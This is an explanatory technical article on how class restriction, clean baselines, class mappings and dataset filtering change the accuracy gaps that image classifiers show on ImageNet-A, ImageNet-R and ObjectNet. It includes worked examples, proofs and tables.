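# How evaluation choices change measured robustness gaps on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

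## How a robustness gap is measured on ImageNet test sets

An image classifier assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers grade it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures that it puts in the right category. The usual test pictures come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. A classifier that scores well on ImageNet often scores worse on other pictures of the same kinds of object, such as drawings, awkward photographs or household items shot from strange angles. The difference between the two scores is its robustness gap, or accuracy gap. A classifier is robust in this sense if its accuracy drops little when the style or setting of the pictures changes but the kinds of object stay the same.

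Measuring the gap takes two test runs and a subtraction. Each run also involves choices that the pictures themselves do not settle.

### ImageNet-1k and its labels

In 2014 the full ImageNet contained about 14 million images, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Most research uses a smaller part, ImageNet-1k, which the organisers of an annual competition fixed so that everybody could train and test on the same images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how they built it. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class). The organisers withheld the labels of a further 100,000 test images, and most papers report accuracy on the validation images instead.

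No ImageNet-1k class contains another. For example, the dataset has 120 dog breeds but no general "dog" class. Many classes are therefore similar, and plain accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so confusing two terriers lowers the score as much as mistaking a terrier for a container ship.

Each image has one label, even if it shows several objects. The organisers searched the web for images of each category and paid online workers to check whether each image contained that object. The workers did not list other objects in the image. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled only "strawberry". A classifier cannot determine from the image which of the two fruits it should name.

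### What a classifier outputs

Given an image, an ImageNet-1k classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the 1,000 classes and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function can convert the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but it preserves their order, so the prediction stays the same.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose label has the highest logit. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest. If a classifier ranks "apple" first and "strawberry" second for the photograph above, it fails on top-1 and passes on top-5. Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five guesses to accommodate such cases. From 2012 the competition used only top-5 accuracy, after they found that top-1, top-5 and a third measure, which penalised distant confusions more heavily, all ranked the competitors in the same order. This agreement is useful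 for picking a winner but less useful for measuring how large a difference is, because two measures can produce the same ranking and still disagree about the distances between competitors.

### The shift sets

A shift set is a test set with ImageNet classes whose images differ in kind from ImageNet's own. Three of them matter most here.

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unedited photographs in 200 classes. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) took images from the nature site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and kept only those that ResNet-50 models, a common type of neural network, got wrong. People can usually still tell what the pictures show. In one example from the paper, classifiers' labels for a swimming alligator change erratically from one frame to the next, and include cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

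ImageNet-R is about medium. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, among them paintings, cartoons, origami, embroidery, toys, tattoos and sculptures. The instructions to ImageNet's original annotators had asked for photographs only, so a classifier trained on ImageNet has met few such pictures. ImageNet-R also has 200 classes, but they are not the same 200 as ImageNet-A's. Nor did a classifier choose its images; human annotators and then graduate students did the filtering. (The entry for ImageNet-R in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, mentions a ResNet-50 filter. That line fits ImageNet-A and seems to be there by mistake.)

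For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) commissioned new photographs. They paid workers to pose objects in their own homes, with a phone interface that randomly assigned a room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. A chair might therefore appear on its side in a washroom. The aim was to avoid the habits of ordinary photography, which usually shows chairs upright and in expected places. Workers submitted 95,824 images, of which 50,000 passed checking. These cover 313 classes of household object, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's. Only the overlapping classes can be used to measure an accuracy gap, because an ImageNet classifier has no output for the rest.

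A fourth set, ImageNetV2, contains 10,000 new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected them for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could.

A gap of a given size on ImageNet-A would not mean the same thing as a gap of that size on ObjectNet. ImageNet-A is hard by construction, because images that a particular kind of network classified correctly were removed. ObjectNet was built by controlling how workers took the photographs, not by selecting images that a classifier got wrong.

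### One image through the evaluation

Suppose the image is a cartoon of a lighthouse from ImageNet-R.

The evaluator first resizes and crops each image, which determines how much of the picture the classifier receives and at what scale. A classifier usually takes a square of a particular size, but an image may be twice as wide as it is high. Standard code resizes the image and keeps a central square, discarding anything near the edges. Hugging Face's *timm documentation*, which covers a library of pretrained image models, lists input sizes of 224, 300 and 320 pixels for different networks. The method for calculating the resized pixels can also vary. Every ObjectNet image also has a red border, one pixel wide, added so that people could spot copies that had leaked into training data. The evaluator has to remove this border before testing.

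Next, the network computes its 1,000 logits. Once the model and the cropped image are fixed, the evaluator has no choices to make at this step. Suppose, for illustration, that "comic book" gets 9.1, "lighthouse" 8.4 and "castle" 6.0, and that every other class gets a lower value.

The evaluator must also choose which classes the model can predict. Under 1,000-way prediction, the model may answer with any ImageNet class. Under restricted prediction, the evaluator compares only the logits of the classes in the test set, of which ImageNet-R has 200. The same model can therefore label the same image of a lighthouse "comic book" under 1,000-way prediction and "lighthouse" under restricted prediction, because "comic book" is an ImageNet class but not an ImageNet-R class. This choice can come down to a few lines of code. Apple's *Source code for data.datasets.classification.imagenet_r*, for example,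 lists the positions of ImageNet-R's classes among ImageNet's 1,000, which an evaluator needs to select the right logits.

The model's answer must then be expressed in the same terms as the test set's labels. This is mostly straightforward for ImageNet-R, because TensorFlow's copy of the dataset labels each image with ImageNet's own class number, from 0 to 999, which can be compared directly with the model's answer. The evaluator must still avoid confusing these numbers with positions in ImageNet-R's list of 200 classes, since the twelfth class on that list is not the twelfth class of ImageNet. ObjectNet has its own class names, so the evaluator needs a class mapping, a table of which ImageNet classes count as correct for each ObjectNet class. In Ali Borji's *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations*, a public collection of code and data, the mapping is a separate file alongside the test scripts.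 Another author might have matched some of the classes differently.

Each answer scores one if it matches the image's label and zero if it does not. The evaluator chooses between top-1 and top-5 scoring and decides how to treat images with more than one defensible answer. For example, if each image has a single label and an image labeled "lighthouse" also shows a castle, the answer "castle" is marked wrong unless someone adds it as a label.

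Accuracy is the average of the ones and zeros over all images, so classes with more images get more weight. This makes no difference on ImageNet's validation set, where every class has 50 images. ObjectNet has about 160 images per class, with a standard deviation of 44, so averaging over images and averaging over classes can give different results. The usual convention is to average over images, as Recht and colleagues do in their definition of test error.

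The final step is to subtract accuracy on the shifted set from clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on ordinary ImageNet validation images. Clean accuracy can be computed over all 1,000 classes or as a matched baseline, which uses only the classes in the shifted set and applies the same prediction rule. For ImageNet-R, the matched baseline uses the 10,000 validation photographs from its 200 classes, a subset called ImageNet-200. ImageNet-A has a different subset, also called ImageNet-200. Published work tends to match the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues compared ImageNet-R with ImageNet-200, and Barbu and colleagues measured ObjectNet's drop from ImageNet accuracy on the overlapping classes. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes accompanying the timm library's scores, compares ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each with a clean run on its own 200 classes, and compares ImageNetV2, which covers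 all of ImageNet's classes, with the full validation set.

### The gap as a formula

For a classifier *f*, the accuracy gap is

$$\text{gap}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f) - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)$$

in percentage points. A classifier with 80% clean accuracy and 60% on the shift set has a gap of 20 points, although it has lost a quarter of its original accuracy. Some papers print error rates instead, which are 100% minus accuracy. The gap is then the shifted error minus the clean error, and it comes to the same number.

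With top-1 scoring, both accuracies have the same form. For a test set *S* of images *x* with labels *y*,

$$\text{acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c\in C} z_c(T(x)) \in M(y)\Big]$$

Here *T* is the resizing and cropping, and *z<sub>c</sub>* is the logit *f* gives to class *c*. *C* is the set of classes allowed as predictions, and *M*(*y*) is the set of answers that count as correct for the label *y*. The bracket equals one if the class in *C* with the highest logit is in *M*(*y*), and zero otherwise. Training fixes the logits *f* gives to any input. The evaluator chooses *T*, *C*, *M* and the clean images, and could also replace the plain average or the top-1 rule.

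A more lenient evaluation can raise accuracy on the shift set without shrinking the gap. If the evaluator applies the same leniency to the clean images, clean accuracy may rise too, and the gap shrinks only if shifted accuracy rises by more. If the evaluator is lenient in only one of the two runs, part of the change in the gap comes from that mismatch, not from the classifier.

### Why the number matters

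People have drawn strong conclusions from these gaps, based on a premise that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) state in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*: if humans have checked that the images in both test sets have correct labels, an ideal classifier should do about equally well on both, and any substantial gap is a shortcoming of the model. Human performance gives this premise some support. The ImageNet-A paper estimates graduate students' accuracy on the dataset at roughly 90%, and Barbu and colleagues report a preliminary figure of around 95% for ObjectNet. However, the ObjectNet figure comes from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene, which is a somewhat different task from choosing one class from a list, as a classifier must.

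Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from ImageNet-A that different networks share the same weaknesses. Barbu and colleagues, who reported a large drop on ObjectNet, went further and wrote that such failures make "safety critical applications for object detection suspect". Other researchers soon treated the finding as established. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Realworld Object Classification*, cites the ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 papers, among others, to support the statement that such networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar kinds of image.

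Studies that use these gaps to compare training methods have reached conflicting conclusions. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) made classifiers more robust to real changes in style, while pretraining on about ten times as much labelled data hardly helped. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most techniques gave no robustness to natural changes in the images. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. They used a stricter score, effective robustness, which counts only accuracy beyond what a model's clean accuracy predicts. They also used different test sets, including ObjectNet and ImageNet-A but not ImageNet-R, so the choice of score may not explain the whole disagreement.

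## Restricting ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R to 200 classes

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted any mistake between classes to be egregious, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than one most people would also make, like taking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. The team therefore avoided classes with very close neighbours, along with rare ones ("snow leopard"), vague ones ("spiral"), ones that often form the background of a picture ("valley") and ones whose appearance had changed a lot since 2012 ("iPod"). They also removed some classes that tend to overlap. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for bees, honeycombs, bee houses and bee eaters (which are birds), and a photograph of a hive may show several of these. ImageNet-A includes only "bee".

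For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues gave similar reasons and added two about artwork. Renditions of some objects, like strawberries, were much easier to find than renditions of others, like radiators. ImageNet also already contains many renditions of a few classes, such as "triceratops", so drawings of them would not be a new kind of image for a classifier trained on it.

The two lists share only 86 classes, among them "lighthouse", "banana" and "grand piano". ImageNet-R contains 31 dog breeds, compared with five in ImageNet-A. It also includes "snow leopard", which ImageNet-A leaves out as too rare, and both "toy poodle" and "standard poodle". Including both poodles fits poorly with the aim of making errors egregious, since they differ mainly in size, which is hard to judge from a cartoon.

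It is easy to score ImageNet-A with the wrong class list, because the appendix of the ImageNet-A paper has two lists under its heading for ImageNet-A classes. The list that begins with goldfish is ImageNet-R's. ImageNet-A's list begins with stingray, as does the copy on the dataset's Hugging Face page, *ImageNet-A*. The appendix also lists 200 classes for ImageNet-O, a companion set for testing whether classifiers detect unfamiliar objects. A classifier restricted to ImageNet-R's list could never give the right answer for 114 of ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

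### Which answers the classifier may give

Choosing 200 classes determines which images are in the test, but not which classes the classifier can predict. The classifier can choose from all 1,000 classes (1,000-way prediction) or only from those 200 (restricted prediction).

Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) describe restricted prediction unusually clearly in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*. They tested several ResNets on ImageNet-A, along with a small add-on network meant to improve uncertainty estimates. For every model, they discarded the logits of the 800 absent classes and then applied the softmax to the remaining 200. Reversing these steps would have produced the same predictions but different confidences, which matter for how ImageNet-A's images were selected.

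There is a good argument that choosing ImageNet-A's classes to avoid forgivable errors works only when predictions are restricted to those classes. The list includes "golden retriever" but not "Labrador retriever". Under 1,000-way prediction, a classifier can still answer "Labrador retriever" for a golden retriever, and the evaluator will count that forgivable error. Graduate students memorised the selected classes to check that no image belonged to more than one of them, but this check did not cover the classes left out. A photograph labelled "bee" may also contain a honeycomb, and under 1,000-way prediction the answer "honeycomb" would be marked wrong.

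However, a classifier in ordinary use is not told that a picture shows one of 200 particular objects. Restricted prediction supplies that information, which can hide real failures. Suppose a classifier responds to the scenery and labels a bison on a hillside "valley". Because "valley" is not one of the 200 classes, restricted prediction rules it out and may turn the failure into a success. Some errors of this kind remain after the restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers associate snow with shovels and dumpsters with garbage trucks, and both "shovel" and "garbage truck" are ImageNet-A classes.

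I would not call either rule wrong.

Restricted prediction measures how well a classifier tells these 200 classes apart, while 1,000-way prediction also requires it to rule out the other 800 ImageNet classes. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time under restricted prediction and 0.1% of the time under 1,000-way prediction. Taori and colleagues give chance performance on ImageNet-A as 0.5%, which fits restricted prediction.

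### Why restriction never lowers accuracy

Switching from 1,000-way to restricted prediction can raise a classifier's accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it cannot lower it. The proof is short. Let *C* be the full set of 1,000 classes, *S* the 200 classes in the test, and *y* the true class of an image, which belongs to *S*. Define the rank of the true class within any set of allowed answers *A* as

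$$r_A(y) = 1 + \big|\{c \in A : z_c > z_y\}\big|$$

This is one plus the number of allowed classes with a higher logit than the true class. Every class in *S* is also in *C*, so the count for *S* cannot exceed the count for *C*, and

$$r_S(y) \le r_C(y)$$

Leaving ties aside, the classifier is right under top-1 scoring when the true class has the highest logit. If that logit is the highest of all 1,000, it is also the highest in any subset that contains the true class, so every image the classifier gets right under 1,000-way prediction stays right under restricted prediction. The same is true of top-5 scoring, where the true class only has to rank in the top 5, because removing other classes can't worsen its rank.

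Restriction rescues an image when two things are true: the highest logit overall belongs to one of the 800 absent classes, and the true class beats the other 199. Call the share of such images in a test set the gain, *G*. Then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{restricted}} = \text{acc}_{1{,}000\text{-way}} + G, \qquad G \ge 0$$

Restricting both the allowed predictions and the test images to a single class would make the test meaningless, because any classifier would score 100%.

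The proof assumes that the logits stay the same, so it does not apply if somebody retrains the network on the 200 classes. It also assumes that the true class is on the list, which fails if the evaluator loads the wrong list. Finally, every answer that the evaluator accepts must be on the list. For example, an evaluator might accept either "bow tie" or "suit" for a photograph of a man wearing both, although only "bow tie" is an ImageNet-A class. A classifier that answers "suit" is right under 1,000-way prediction, but once restriction removes that answer, its next choice might be "academic gown", which is wrong.

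### Why the gap can still grow

If the evaluator restricts the answers in both test runs and keeps the images the same, the gap changes by the difference between the two gains:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{restricted}} = \text{gap}_{1{,}000\text{-way}} - (G_{\text{shift}} - G_{\text{clean}})$$

The gap therefore grows if restriction rescues a larger share of the clean images than of the shifted ones.

The gap can grow or shrink, as this invented example shows. The clean test has two photographs of lighthouses, and the shift set has two cartoons of lighthouses. Classifiers F and G both get photograph 1 right and cartoon 2 wrong under either rule. The table gives their highest logits for photograph 2 and cartoon 1. "Lighthouse" and "castle" are ImageNet-R classes, while "breakwater" and "comic book" are ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-R.

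| Classifier and image | Lighthouse | Castle | Breakwater | Comic book | 1,000-way answer | Restricted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, photograph 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | castle | castle |
| F, cartoon 1 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | comic book | lighthouse |
| G, photograph 2 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 1 | breakwater | lighthouse |
| G, cartoon 1 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 7 | castle | castle |

Under 1,000-way prediction, F and G each classify one of two photographs and neither of two cartoons correctly, so both have a gap of 50 points. Restricting the classes corrects one of F's cartoon predictions, which gives F 50% on both sets and no gap. For G, it corrects the other photograph prediction instead, which gives G 100% on photographs, 0% on cartoons and a gap of 100 points.

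With real classifiers, restriction may shrink the gap, because it can only correct images that the classifier gets wrong, and classifiers get more of the shifted images wrong. But if most errors on cartoons are confusions among the 200 classes, restriction will correct few of them. The ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R papers report one accuracy per model and test set, so their results don't show whether the gap shrinks. An evaluator who has saved all 1,000 logits for each image can compute accuracy with and without the restriction, without running the network again.

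### Which clean accuracy to subtract from

The clean baseline has a larger and more easily documented effect. In the ImageNet-R paper, Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 has a top-1 error of 63.9% on ImageNet-R and 7.9% on the matching ImageNet-200 photographs, so its accuracies are 36.1% and 92.1%, a gap of 56.0 points.

ResNet-50 scores about 76% on the full validation set, with all 1,000 classes, as Taori and colleagues note. Subtracting its 36.1% on ImageNet-R gives a gap of about 40 points. That is 16 points smaller than the gap measured with 200 classes, although the network and the ImageNet-R images are the same.

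The clean accuracy of 92.1% is higher than 76% for two possible reasons. The 200 classes may be easier to recognise than the average ImageNet class, and the classifier may have fewer wrong answers to choose from. Separating these requires a third measurement: accuracy on the ImageNet-200 photographs under 1,000-way prediction. Call it *a*. Then

$$92.1 - 76 = \underbrace{(a - 76)}_{\text{different classes}} + \underbrace{(92.1 - a)}_{\text{fewer answers}}$$

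This assumes that the 92.1% comes from restricted prediction. The paper's main text describes ImageNet-200 as ImageNet data restricted to 200 classes, which specifies the images but not which logits were compared. Restricted prediction is more likely because 92.1% would be remarkably high for this network if it could still mistake any of the 31 dog breeds on the list for one of the 89 other breeds in ImageNet.

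If *a* were 82%, for example, easier classes would explain 6 of the 16 points and the shorter list of answers would explain 10. But *a* might be below 76% if dog breeds are hard enough to tell apart, since they make up 12% of ImageNet's classes and more than 15% of ImageNet-R's. The class effect would then be negative, and the shorter list would explain more than 16 points. The proof above shows only that *a* cannot be higher than 92.1%.

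The matched baseline avoids the problem with the 40-point figure, which compares a restricted score on 200 selected classes with an unrestricted score on all 1,000. That comparison makes the classifier look more robust than it is, because only its shifted score benefits from an easier task. For those who prefer 1,000-way prediction, subtracting the 1,000-way score on ImageNet-R from *a* also gives a fair comparison.

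The same arithmetic applies to ImageNet-A. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, ordinary classifiers usually score 90% or more on clean images of its 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, scores 2.16% on ImageNet-A, so its gap is about 88 points or more. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scores 2.17%.

| Network and shift set | Accuracy on shift set | Gap from matched baseline | Gap from all-class accuracy |
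|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 36.1% | 56.0 points | about 40 points |
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch, ImageNet-A | 2.17% | about 88 points or more | about 74 points |

With accuracy this close to zero, the ImageNet-A gap nearly equals the clean accuracy. Any change in clean accuracy therefore changes the gap by about the same amount, and a classifier can appear more fragile simply because its clean accuracy is higher.

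Even careful papers can fail to distinguish error on ImageNet-200 from error on all of ImageNet. An appendix caption in the ImageNet-R paper gives a ResNeXt-50 an "ImageNet error rate" of 7.1%. This is almost certainly its error on ImageNet-200, because a ResNet-50 of about the same size has an error of roughly 24% on the full validation set. Readers who take the caption literally would greatly overestimate the network's accuracy.

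### How restricted prediction shaped ImageNet-A

For ImageNet-A, restricted prediction affects more than the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues also used it to decide which images to keep.

They ran two ResNet-50s, both trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on every image they had downloaded. They had trained one further on the 200 classes alone. They left the other unchanged and used only 200 of its 1,000 logits. The two networks were about equally accurate on clean images of the 200 classes.

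Each network classified ten crops of each image. An image was kept only if both networks misclassified all ten crops and neither gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

Some confusions, such as between Persian cat and lynx, were still far more common than others. The authors wanted a wide variety of errors, so they drew up a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. Finally, they selected by hand from this shortlist clear images that showed only one of the classes.

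"Natural Adversarial Examples" gives the numbers for dragonflies. Filtering with the two networks reduced 81,413 downloaded images to 8,925, or about 11%. The shortlist had 1,452, which must have included at least 97 different wrong answers if each could appear only 15 times. The researchers picked 80 of these for the dataset, about one in every thousand downloaded, and say they could have picked hundreds more with more time. An accuracy of 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't estimate how often a classifier would recognise a dragonfly in photographs from iNaturalist, because the filtering had already removed most of the photographs it would have got right.

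Restricting the classes made this filter stricter in two ways. First, the filter removed images that the network classified correctly among 200 classes but not among 1,000. A filter based on 1,000-way prediction would have kept them. It would also have kept every image that the 200-way filter kept, because the proof above implies that an image misclassified among 200 classes must also be misclassified among 1,000.

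The other effect concerns the 15% threshold. When an evaluator discards classes before applying the softmax, the remaining probabilities grow so that they still add up to one:

$$p_S(y) = \frac{p_C(y)}{\sum_{c \in S} p_C(c)}$$

Suppose a network gives "dragonfly" a probability of 8% among all 1,000 classes, and the 200 ImageNet-A classes together hold 50%. Restricting the network to those 200 classes raises the probability of "dragonfly" to 16% (8/50). If the authors computed confidence after restriction, as Lu and colleagues later did in their evaluation, they would have deleted the image for exceeding the 15% limit. The confidence would have been well under the limit if they computed it over all 1,000 classes.

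### Why the copy of ResNet-50 matters

The authors deleted every image that the filter's ResNet-50 got right, so the same network with the same weights must score 0% on ImageNet-A when tested on one of the ten crops they used. This holds under either prediction rule. The score is worse than random guessing, but it results from how they made the dataset and gives no information about how well the network recognises objects.

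A downloaded pretrained ResNet-50 may have the same weights that were used to select ImageNet-A's images, or similar ones. *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the notes accompanying the timm library's scores, gives 0% as the expected accuracy for a typical ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch that scored 2.17%. It has the same architecture and was trained on the same kind of data, but it started from different random weights, so it makes somewhat different mistakes.

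A two-point difference is negligible next to a gap of 88 points, but it matters a great deal in comparisons between training methods, where the differences are often just as small. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image. It scored 1.68%, slightly worse than the fresh copy, but would look like an improvement over a downloaded network at 0%. AlexNet, a 2012 network much weaker than a ResNet-50, would also look better by that comparison, since it scores 1.77%.

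Training a new copy does not remove all of the filter's effect, however. Lu and colleagues trained 30 ResNet-50s independently and combined their predictions, which often improves accuracy. On ImageNet-A, accuracy did not rise as they added more networks, although deeper ResNets did score higher. They suggest that images chosen to trick one ResNet-50 may trick a whole group of them. If so, part of the difficulty comes from the architecture rather than one particular set of weights.

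Other evidence suggests that much of the difficulty is more general. The filter used neither DenseNet-121 nor VGG-16, yet DenseNet-121 does no better than the fresh ResNet-50, and VGG-16, which has a different design again, scores only 2.63%. These results support the paper's conclusion about shared weaknesses, but they do not show that the weaknesses are as severe on unfiltered photographs.

### What to look for in papers and code

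To compare two published scores, a reader needs to know the class list, prediction rule and clean baseline behind each. These details are often scattered. For instance, Taori and colleagues say they took clean images from the same 200 classes as ImageNet-A, but the reader has to infer their prediction rule from the chance level in a footnote. The timm library keeps separate files of clean results for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

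Code can be just as hard to interpret. Apple's *imagenet_a.py* (2024) converts ImageNet-A's class numbers, which run from 0 to 199, into the corresponding numbers among ImageNet's 1,000. This suits 1,000-way prediction, but it also works for restricted prediction if code elsewhere in the program sets the other 800 logits to minus infinity, so that they can never be the highest. An evaluator can also restrict the answers by copying the 200 relevant logits into a shorter list. The evaluator should then keep the original class numbers, because they match positions in the shorter list.

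If an evaluator compares 1,000-way answers with the original ImageNet-A labels without converting them, every label is wrong. Stingray is number 0 in ImageNet-A and number 6 in ImageNet, and because both lists are in the same order, every later class also has an ImageNet number at least 6 higher than its ImageNet-A number. Accuracy falls to nearly zero, which is easy to mistake for a normal result on this dataset, especially with a ResNet-50. A stronger network is a better test of the code. DeiT-base, a vision transformer (a network built without the convolutions that ResNets use), scores 28.2% in the ImageNet-A paper, so a result near zero would point to a bug.

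Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-R and several kinds of altered image in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, but their main text does not give the prediction rule for ImageNet-R. They state that they gave CLIP models, which match images to written descriptions, the names of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In a separate comparison with people, who had to choose among ten classes, they limited the models to the same ten for fairness.

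The clean baseline matters for their results as well. For most of their tests, they had each image both before and after alteration, and could count how many correct answers the alteration spoiled. A cartoon in ImageNet-R has no original photograph to go back to. For cases like this, they take accuracy on a stand-in set of clean images and calculate what fraction of it the model loses:

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{stand-in}} - \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{stand-in}}}$$

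Zimmerli and colleagues checked this approximation on 19 alterations for which they had both versions of the images, and it was 3.09 percentage points too low on average. In the main text, they require only that the stand-in resemble the missing originals. For ImageNet-R, the stand-in could be the 200 matching classes (ImageNet-200) or the whole validation set. Using the ResNet-50 figures from the ImageNet-R paper, the loss is about 61% with ImageNet-200 and about 53% with the full validation set. This difference is more than twice the approximation's average error.

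## Matching ObjectNet's objects to ImageNet's classes

The classes in ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R come from ImageNet, so an evaluator only needs the list of the 200 classes each dataset uses. ObjectNet started from a list of household objects. To score an ImageNet classifier on it, someone must first decide which ImageNet classes count as a "chair", a "pop can" or a "winter glove", and some of ObjectNet's objects have no good counterpart in ImageNet.

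### The 2019 study

Barbu and colleagues began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 because workers could not easily or safely move them, because they raised privacy concerns, or because people disagreed about what they were (armbands, for example). They dropped another 52 that were too rare, which left 313.

Each worker picked an object from ten options, described in a few words. The descriptions usually had no picture, because an example might have steered workers towards typical specimens. The worker's phone then showed a box turning into the required pose, with its faces labelled as sides of the object, such as the front and top of a chair. The assigned room was a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom, and the camera angle was from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. With 50 rotations, this makes 600 combinations. An average class has far fewer images, so most combinations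 never occur for a given class.

The largest group of rejected images, 23% of all submissions, consisted of photographs of screens, taken by workers who did not have the object. Barbu and colleagues removed these because models recognise them very easily. This was reasonable, since workers were supposed to photograph real objects, but it also made the test harder. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds.

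The team tested six ImageNet-trained networks, chosen as top performers of their years: AlexNet (2012), VGG-19 (2014), ResNet-152 (2016), Inception-v4 (2017), and NASNet-A and PNASNet-5L (both 2018). Their accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes, under both top-1 and top-5 scoring.

ResNet-152's results show that the "40-45%" drop Barbu and colleagues report is in percentage points, not a share of the original accuracy. The network scores 29% on the shared ObjectNet classes, so a drop of 40 to 45 points implies a clean accuracy of 69% to 74%. That is plausible for a network that Taori and colleagues list at 78% on all of ImageNet. A relative drop of 40% to 45% would imply a clean accuracy of only about 50%.

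The main figure of the ObjectNet paper plots top-1 and top-5 accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, on ImageNet images of the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet, and on ObjectNet. Newer networks do better on all three, but their accuracy on ObjectNet stays far below the other two.

The curve for the shared classes is the matched baseline. Barbu and colleagues describe these classes as only slightly more difficult than the average ImageNet class, so matching the baseline shrinks the gap a little. Based on the figures above, ResNet-152's gap appears to be about 49 points from the all-class baseline and 40 to 45 from the matched one. On ImageNet-R, however, matching the baseline widened ResNet-50's gap from about 40 points to 56, so an evaluator can't assume that an unmatched baseline always understates the gap.

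Barbu and colleagues also tried to measure how much each control contributed to the drop. For every class, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank across classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The best and worst settings differed by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the controls account for much of the drop.

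This method exaggerates the effect, because ranking the rooms within each class produces a difference even if the room does not matter. An average class has about 40 images per room. If a network's true accuracy on that class were 29% in every room, chance alone would separate the best and worst rooms by about 15 points on average. With three viewpoints, the gap would be about 11 points. Rooms and camera angles may still matter a good deal, but these figures don't show how much.

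### The mapping, entry by entry

Borji's *ObjectNet Reanalysis and Annotations* includes a copy of the mapping file, and the scoring code shows how to use it. The name of an image's folder, such as "alarm_clock", gives its ObjectNet class, "Alarm clock". The mapping file lists "analog clock" and "digital clock" as the matching ImageNet classes. The code then looks up the name of the network's predicted class and checks whether it is on that list.

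Matching classes by number is less reliable than matching them by name. Another file in the collection converts PyTorch's ImageNet class numbers into those used in the 2012 competition, where PyTorch's class 0 is number 355. An evaluator who mixes up the two numberings will mark correct answers wrong.

The table shows some of the 113 entries.

| ObjectNet class | ImageNet classes that count as correct | How well they fit |
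|---|---|---|
| Banana | banana | Same object |
| Pen | ballpoint; quill; fountain pen | Cover most pens between them |
| Chair | barber chair; folding chair; rocking chair | No class for an ordinary dining chair |
| Pop can | pop bottle | Different container |
| Winter glove | mitten | Most gloves have separate fingers |
| Coffee/French press | espresso maker | Different device |
| Plate | plate | Same name, but ImageNet's concept is a meal served on a plate |

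Nine of the 113 ObjectNet classes in the mapping match more than one ImageNet class, so the mapping covers 125 ImageNet classes. "Chair" matches barber chair, folding chair and rocking chair. ImageNet has no class for a plain kitchen chair, so a classifier trained on ImageNet is scored as correct on one only if it predicts one of these three inaccurate labels.

Classes with the same name can refer to different things. ImageNet's "plate" class uses a WordNet entry, listed among foods, that means a main course served on a plate, but ObjectNet's workers photographed the plate itself. It is also odd that the mapping matches ObjectNet's French press to ImageNet's espresso maker but leaves out ObjectNet's "Coffee machine" class, which seems closer.

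ResNet-152's results on individual classes suggest that such mismatches matter. Barbu and colleagues report that it scores 60% to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills, which all have close ImageNet counterparts, but below 5% on French presses and plates. However, it also scores below 5% on pitchers, which have their own ImageNet class, so a poor mapping can't be the only cause of low scores. Separately, some ObjectNet labels are wrong or easy to confuse with others.

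The mapping can also be too narrow. It accepts only "laptop" for ObjectNet's "Laptop (open)", so a classifier that answers "notebook computer", a separate ImageNet class, gets no credit. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats the two names as interchangeable when scoring models on ImageNet.

The other 200 ObjectNet classes, among them scissors, forks and toothbrushes, are left out. Some of these omissions are debatable, such as "handbag", since ImageNet has a class called "purse". The 113 classes that remain contain 18,574 images, or 37% of the dataset, so a published ObjectNet score for an ImageNet classifier usually excludes most of ObjectNet's photographs.

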